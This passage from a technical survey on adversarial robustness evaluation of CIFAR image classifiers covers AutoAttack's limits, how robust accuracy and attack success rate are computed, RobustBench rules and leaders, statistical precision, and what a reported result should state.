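Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, designers can run it on every version of a defence and publish the version that scores best. If many groups try many ideas and keep those with high accuracy under AutoAttack, some of the networks they keep will be robust and others will be ones on which AutoAttack happens to fail, even if nobody cheats. FGSM training is an extreme case of the same problem, because the training itself selects weights that defeat one particular attack.

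Clear cases of deliberate fitting to AutoAttack are hard to find, but there is good evidence that a defence can pass it and still be weak. AutoAttack missed most of the errors that adaptive attacks found in "Ensemble everything everywhere". Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no fixed procedure could replace adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they examined.

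The main reply is that AutoAttack's fixed settings remove an older and more common problem, in which designers who choose the attack themselves accidentally weaken it with a poor step size or an unsuitable loss. The 2020 evaluation showed how often this happened. AutoAttack's parts also fail for different reasons, so a defence has to withstand a gradient-free search as well as several gradient attacks.

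Later attacks provide some further evidence that AutoAttack's accuracy estimates are reliable. A³ and MALT lowered the accuracy of most of the leading adversarially trained networks by only a tenth of a percentage point or less. They should have lowered it by whole points if the networks owed much of their accuracy to AutoAttack's particular weaknesses. This evidence is only partial, because both attacks are closely related to the ones in AutoAttack and could share their weaknesses.

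Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not a definitive one, and one of their own results shows that it can overestimate robustness. AutoAttack left Xiao's network with 18.50% accuracy, while Square Attack alone, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, left it with 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

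## How attack success is reported for standard and robust models

AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Xiao's network from 79.28% to 18.50%. A paper about the defence would report the 18.50% accuracy, while a paper about the attack could report the same run as a 76.7% success rate. Accuracy is a percentage of all test images, while this success rate is a percentage of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, so the choice of measure can change which of two networks looks more robust.

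### What to divide by

Let N be the number of test images, M the number that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and R the number that it still classifies correctly afterwards. Then

- clean accuracy = M/N
- robust accuracy = R/N
- robust error = 1 − R/N
- attack success rate = (M − R)/M = 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy)

Robust error includes images the network misclassified without any attack, while the success rate excludes them. The table applies the formulas to the two wide CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues attacked with PGD at 8/255.

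| | Standard | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Robust error | 96.5% | 54.2% |
| Attack success rate | 96.3% | 47.5% |
| Drop in accuracy, (M − R)/N | 91.7% | 41.5% |

For the standard network, robust error and success rate are almost equal because it classifies nearly every clean image correctly. For the PGD-trained network, they differ by 6.7 points. The drop in accuracy is lower than both, so reporting it as the success rate makes an attack look weaker than it is. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − success rate), so readers can convert between robust accuracy and success rate only if a paper also gives clean accuracy.

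Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 15 attacks on 16 models, eight of them for CIFAR-10, and wrote out their definitions in full. With C for the predicted label, A(x) for the attacked version of image x, and t for the target class, they are

- accuracy = (number of images with C(A(x)) = y) / N
- untargeted success rate = (number with C(x) = y and C(A(x)) ≠ y) / M
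- targeted success rate = (number with C(A(x)) = t) / N

The targeted rate is a fraction of all N images, so it includes images that the model already classified as t before the attack. Targeted and untargeted rates from the same paper therefore have different denominators.

The accuracy formula uses only the model's prediction on the attacked image, so if the model gets a clean image wrong and the attack happens to correct it, the image counts as correct. Mądry and colleagues' wide FGSM-trained network had 90.3% clean accuracy and 95.1% accuracy under FGSM, which converts to a success rate of −5.3%. AutoAttack avoids this by counting misclassified clean images as errors from the start.

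Reporting M removes most of the ambiguity. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports it for three robust CIFAR-10 models, which correctly classified 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of the 10,000 clean test images.

### Which figure suits which paper

An attack paper compares several attacks on the same model, so M is the same for all of them and either figure gives the same ranking. The success rate is the more natural choice for such a paper because it leaves out images that the model already gets wrong, which can't be used to judge the attack.

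A defence paper compares different models, and M differs between them. A useless classifier that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy, but the attack success rate against it is 0%, the best score a defence can get.

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes a five-layer network, trained to make its robustness easier to prove, with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. A much larger network by Rebuffi and colleagues has 92.23% and 66.58%. The attack success rates, measured over the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, are 27.0% and 27.8%. The small network therefore looks slightly more robust by success rate, although it misclassifies twice as many images under attack.

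Some papers combine clean and robust accuracy into one score. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports their ordinary mean and their harmonic mean, which are 67.2 and 63.6 for a small CIFAR-10 network with 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy. The ordinary mean is risky on its own because high clean accuracy can make up for a lack of robust accuracy. RobustBench's standard model, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, has an ordinary mean of 47.4, compared with 38.7 for the five-layer network, but its harmonic mean is zero. Bunzel argues against any single score because it doesn't show how much of each accuracy a model gave up.

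### Standard models at the ceiling

At 8/255, success rates on standard models are too close to 100% to distinguish good attacks from each other. The table shows Dong and colleagues' results for a standard ResNet-56, with 92.6% clean accuracy, and for a PGD-trained network. Each radius listed is the median, over the test images, of the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded. The last three attacks use only the model's output scores and could query the model up to 20,000 times.

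| Attack | Standard: accuracy at 8/255 | Standard: median radius | PGD-trained: accuracy at 8/255 | PGD-trained: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.6% | 0.005 | 56.0% | 0.039 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.0% | 0.002 | 48.3% | 0.030 |
| The same with momentum | 0.0% | 0.003 | 50.9% | 0.032 |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.003 | 56.5% | 0.040 |
| NES | 0.0% | 0.004 | 65.5% | 0.048 |
| SPSA | 0.0% | 0.003 | 61.1% | 0.042 |
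| NATTACK | 0.0% | 0.002 | 48.6% | 0.030 |

Six of the seven attacks made the standard network misclassify every image. Against the same six, the PGD-trained network kept between 48.3% and 65.5% accuracy. A 100% success rate on a standard CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 therefore shows only that an attack is better than FGSM.

When an attack leaves an undefended model with no accuracy, the simplest remedy is to also report results at a smaller radius, such as 1/255 or 2/255 on CIFAR. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) did this in a comparison that includes face classifiers but no CIFAR results. Its undefended models had no accuracy left at a radius of 0.031, so it also reports results at 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001.

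*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which also doesn't concern CIFAR, kept its radii but used the weaker FGSM and PGD attacks because AutoAttack left nearly all of its non-robust models below 10% accuracy. The weaker attacks spread out the models' accuracies, but the differences partly reflect how badly the attack works on each model rather than how robust the model is. FGSM had ranked two standard CIFAR networks in the wrong order in Devaguptapu and colleagues' tests, so a strong attack at a small radius is the better choice.

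Reporting the median smallest successful radius avoids having to pick a radius. In the table, this median is between half a level and 1.3 levels for the standard network. The values are rounded to 0.001, about a quarter of a level, so the true gap between reported values of 0.002 and 0.003 could be anything from almost nothing to half a level. Papers that compare attacks on standard models should print more digits and say whether the median includes images the model misclassified before the attack, counted as having a radius of zero.

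Attacks such as FAB search for the smallest perturbation directly. For PGD, both Dong and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend a binary search over the radius for each image. Six runs narrow a range of 8 levels to an eighth of a level. The search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one radius also succeeds at every larger one, which is not true of FGSM because it can overshoot.

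Sorting these radii gives a curve of accuracy at every radius, which Scionis and colleagues want as the main result of any evaluation. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. For attacks with no size limit, they recommend reporting the distance instead of the success rate, because the success rate should always be 100%.

Dong and colleagues argue for reporting curves because the ranking of defences can change along them. TRADES had higher accuracy than the PGD-trained network at 0.05 but lower accuracy at 0.15. However, 0.15 is 38 levels, well past the 27 at which boxes around training images of different classes begin to overlap, which weakens the example. Redgrave and Czajka's two training methods are a better example because they swapped places between 1/255 and 8/255, radii that people actually use.

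A third option is to report how much computation an attack needs to succeed. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries, and regard a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps as more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after 10. For a standard model, an attack paper could report the median number of gradients computed before the first error. This median should be reported with the step size, because an attack with longer steps crosses the l-infinity box much sooner.

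### Counting each image's worst result

An attacker needs only one attack to work, so an evaluator who runs several should count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Averaging the accuracies can make a model that nearly always fails look partly robust. The four attacks in AutoAttack, run separately, left Chan's CIFAR-10 network with 2.06%, 0.53%, 58.13% and 71.43% accuracy. The average is 33.0%, but the network classified only 0.26% of the images correctly under all four.

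The lowest of the separate accuracies is closer to the accuracy under all attacks combined, but it can still be too high because different attacks break different images. Suppose one attack leaves 60% accuracy and another leaves 55%. The combined accuracy is 55% if the second attack breaks every image that the first breaks, but 15% if they break entirely different images. Readers can't tell which is true from the two accuracies, so the evaluator has to keep the result for each image.

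The same applies to restarts. The average accuracy over ten restarts is a more precise estimate of the accuracy under one run, so it doesn't fall as the number of restarts grows.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports, alongside its AutoAttack results, a figure that counts an image as robust if the model classifies it correctly when clean and under FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and an attack on the CW loss. Because the clean image is included, an image the model originally misclassified doesn't count as robust even if the attacks correct the mistake.

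Averages make sense when there is no attacker. RobustBench also tests models on images with noise, blur and similar damage, and Croce and colleagues average the results over the types and strengths of damage because nobody is choosing the worst one. But they list averaging over attacks among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

For models with random components, the evaluator also has to state whether an attack counts as successful if the model misclassifies the input in a single run or only if it does so in most runs.

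### How precise the figures are

If the test images are a random sample of similar photographs, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on N images is

√( p·(1 − p) / N )

At 45.8% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000, which gives 95% ranges of about 44.8% to 46.8% and 42.7% to 48.9%. The standard error of a success rate uses M instead of N. If an attack leaves none of 1,000 images correctly classified, the true accuracy under that attack could be as high as about 0.3%.

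Two attacks can be compared more precisely when they are run on the same images. Suppose a new attack breaks 100 images that the old one missed, and misses 20 that the old one broke. On 10,000 images, accuracy is 0.8 points lower under the new attack than under the old one. The standard error of that difference is only 0.11 points, because only the 120 images on which the attacks differ contribute to it. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points and make a clear improvement look like noise.

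AutoAttack's results barely vary between random seeds. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on a CIFAR-10 and a CIFAR-100 network, and the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for both. Each run on the CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor, which explains why people use fewer images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a shortened attack and 2,500 images, and got accuracies about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. The smaller sample could explain this difference as easily as the shorter attack.

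Results vary more between training runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 four times with its fast method and reported an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. This is 0.46 points better than the best earlier fast method, a gap that one unusually good or bad run could easily create or erase. Without the paper's safeguard, about half the runs collapsed, and reporting only the surviving runs would have given an excellent average that hid these failures.

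### Unfair comparisons between models

Comparing accuracies measured under different attacks is a basic mistake. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same CIFAR-10 models. Comparing the PGD-50 figure with another model's AutoAttack result would favor these models by almost nine percentage points.

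Reported results also depend on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, the evaluator tests. Adversarially trained networks can lose robustness on test images late in training even while the training loss is still falling, which Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe as robust overfitting in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. If designers pick the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, the reported figure is too high, because some of that checkpoint's lead is due to chance on those images.

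Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this by setting aside 1,024 training images and choosing the checkpoint that did best on them under PGD-40. A set this small makes the choice noisy, but the noise doesn't inflate the test result. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested the last checkpoint and kept all 50,000 images for training.

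Extra training data can affect robust accuracy more than the training method does. Gowal and colleagues trained the same large network with and without additional real images. According to RobustBench, the extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.03% to 36.88% on CIFAR-100. Synthetic images have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues' smaller vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had 56.85% accuracy under PGD-40 after training on CIFAR-10 images alone and 73.77% after training with 90% synthetic images.

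RobustBench marks entries that used extra real data, but it mentions synthetic images only in a note. Bartoldson and colleagues' leading network is therefore listed as using no extra data, although it was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10's training set contains. This is defensible because the usual image generators learn from CIFAR's own training images, but the approach requires far more computation than ordinary adversarial training.

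Network size also has a large effect on robust accuracy. In tests by Rebuffi and colleagues, all using one million synthetic images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 56.66% for an 18-layer network to 60.73% for a widened 28-layer one and 64.20% for a widened 70-layer one. Longer training helps too, and Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer improved from 71.31% to 72.52% when they tripled the number of epochs. A new defence that reaches 52% on a small network can therefore be an advance, even though the best leaderboard results are above 70%. The fair comparison is with other methods on the same network and data, which is how *Robust Alignment* presents its results.

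### RobustBench: the rules and the current leaders

RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, always give the same output for the same image, and do not solve an optimisation problem each time they classify. Defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works reliably on them. They admit that the rules could discourage useful research and plan to relax them if such a test appears.

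A RobustBench entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the model's weights, so that the RobustBench team can run AutoAttack themselves. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, its gradient-free part, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Xiao's network triggered this warning, and 30 restarts of Square Attack then reduced the network's accuracy to 7.40%.

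Anyone may submit a stronger evaluation. The leaderboard has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. RobustBench describes this as the figure of interest for each model.

Which model currently ranks first depends on that column. MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues (2024), adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its features. Bunzel, who ranked models by AutoAttack alone, put it first on both CIFAR datasets. But an adaptive attack that used a substitute gradient for the added operation lowered its accuracy by more than 2 points on each. The leaderboards list three CIFAR networks with MeanSparse, and under the stronger attack all three are slightly less robust than the same networks without it.

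The table gives leading results at 8/255 from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, plus results for Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, which RobustBench doesn't list. Bai and colleagues' MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with a standard one. The success rates are calculated from clean accuracy and the best known robust accuracy, or from clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack for Wu's models.

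| Dataset and rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | Bartoldson | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2nd | Amini | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5th | Wang | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, unlisted | Wu | 95.76% | 74.97% | – | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 1st | Wang | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
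| CIFAR-100, 2nd | Amini | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 3rd | Bai | 83.08% | 41.91% | 41.80% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100, unlisted | Wu | 82.45% | 44.07% | – | 46.5% |

The newest entries on RobustBench date from 2024, so the leaderboard is no longer a complete record. Wu and colleagues presented a transformer at the AAAI conference in 2025 and claimed a gain of 3.9 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That gain is over an entry at 71.07%, and the gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' network is 1.3 points. The transformer is ahead because it classifies more clean images correctly. On both datasets, attacks succeed on a slightly larger share of those images than they do against the top entries.

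*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports even higher figures of 76.63% on CIFAR-10, with a margin of 0.76 points, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Its model is random, so RobustBench's rules exclude it, and the evaluation used the version of AutoAttack for random models. These figures need to be tested with adaptive attacks, like those that succeeded against "Ensemble everything everywhere", which is also random, before anyone compares them with the leaderboard.

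### Why CIFAR-100 figures are so much lower

Bunzel counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, with an average robust accuracy of 53.4%, and 38 CIFAR-100 models with an average of 32.1%. Wang and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they used the same large network design and the same number of synthetic images for both datasets. Their robust accuracy is 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, a gap of 28 points.

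About half of this gap comes from clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 75.8% of the images the network classified correctly also withstood AutoAttack. If the same share had survived on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy there would have been 57.0%. The remaining 14 points come from the attack breaking a larger share of the initially correct images on CIFAR-100. For the small network in *Robust Alignment*, which has 56.92% clean and 28.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy explains about two thirds of the gap.

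Much of the difference in clean accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 exists before any adversarial training, because CIFAR-100 has fewer training images per class and more classes that look alike. Bunzel reports that a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

A plausible reason for the larger losses under attack is that an untargeted attack on CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes to reach instead of nine, and some of them may be close by. So a defence that scores 43% on CIFAR-100 isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 60% on CIFAR-10, and results on the two datasets belong in separate rankings.

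### What a result must state

To repeat a measurement, or to compare another one with it fairly, a reader needs to know:

- the dataset, how many test images the evaluator used, and which ones if not all 10,000
- clean accuracy on those same images, or the number initially correct
- the norm, the radius and the pixel scale, with any normalisation inside the model
- the attack, the software library and its version, and every setting: loss, targets, number of steps, step size, starting point, restarts and random seed
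- whether the figure is robust accuracy, robust error or a success rate, and what it divides by
- how the evaluator combined several attacks or restarts for each image
- the network's design and size, the number of training epochs, and all training data, including synthetic images
- how the designers chose the checkpoint, and on which images
- the number of training runs, the spread between them, and how many collapsed
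- any random or non-differentiable part of the model, and how the attack dealt with it
- where to download the weights and the attacked images, so that others can check the labels and the size of each change
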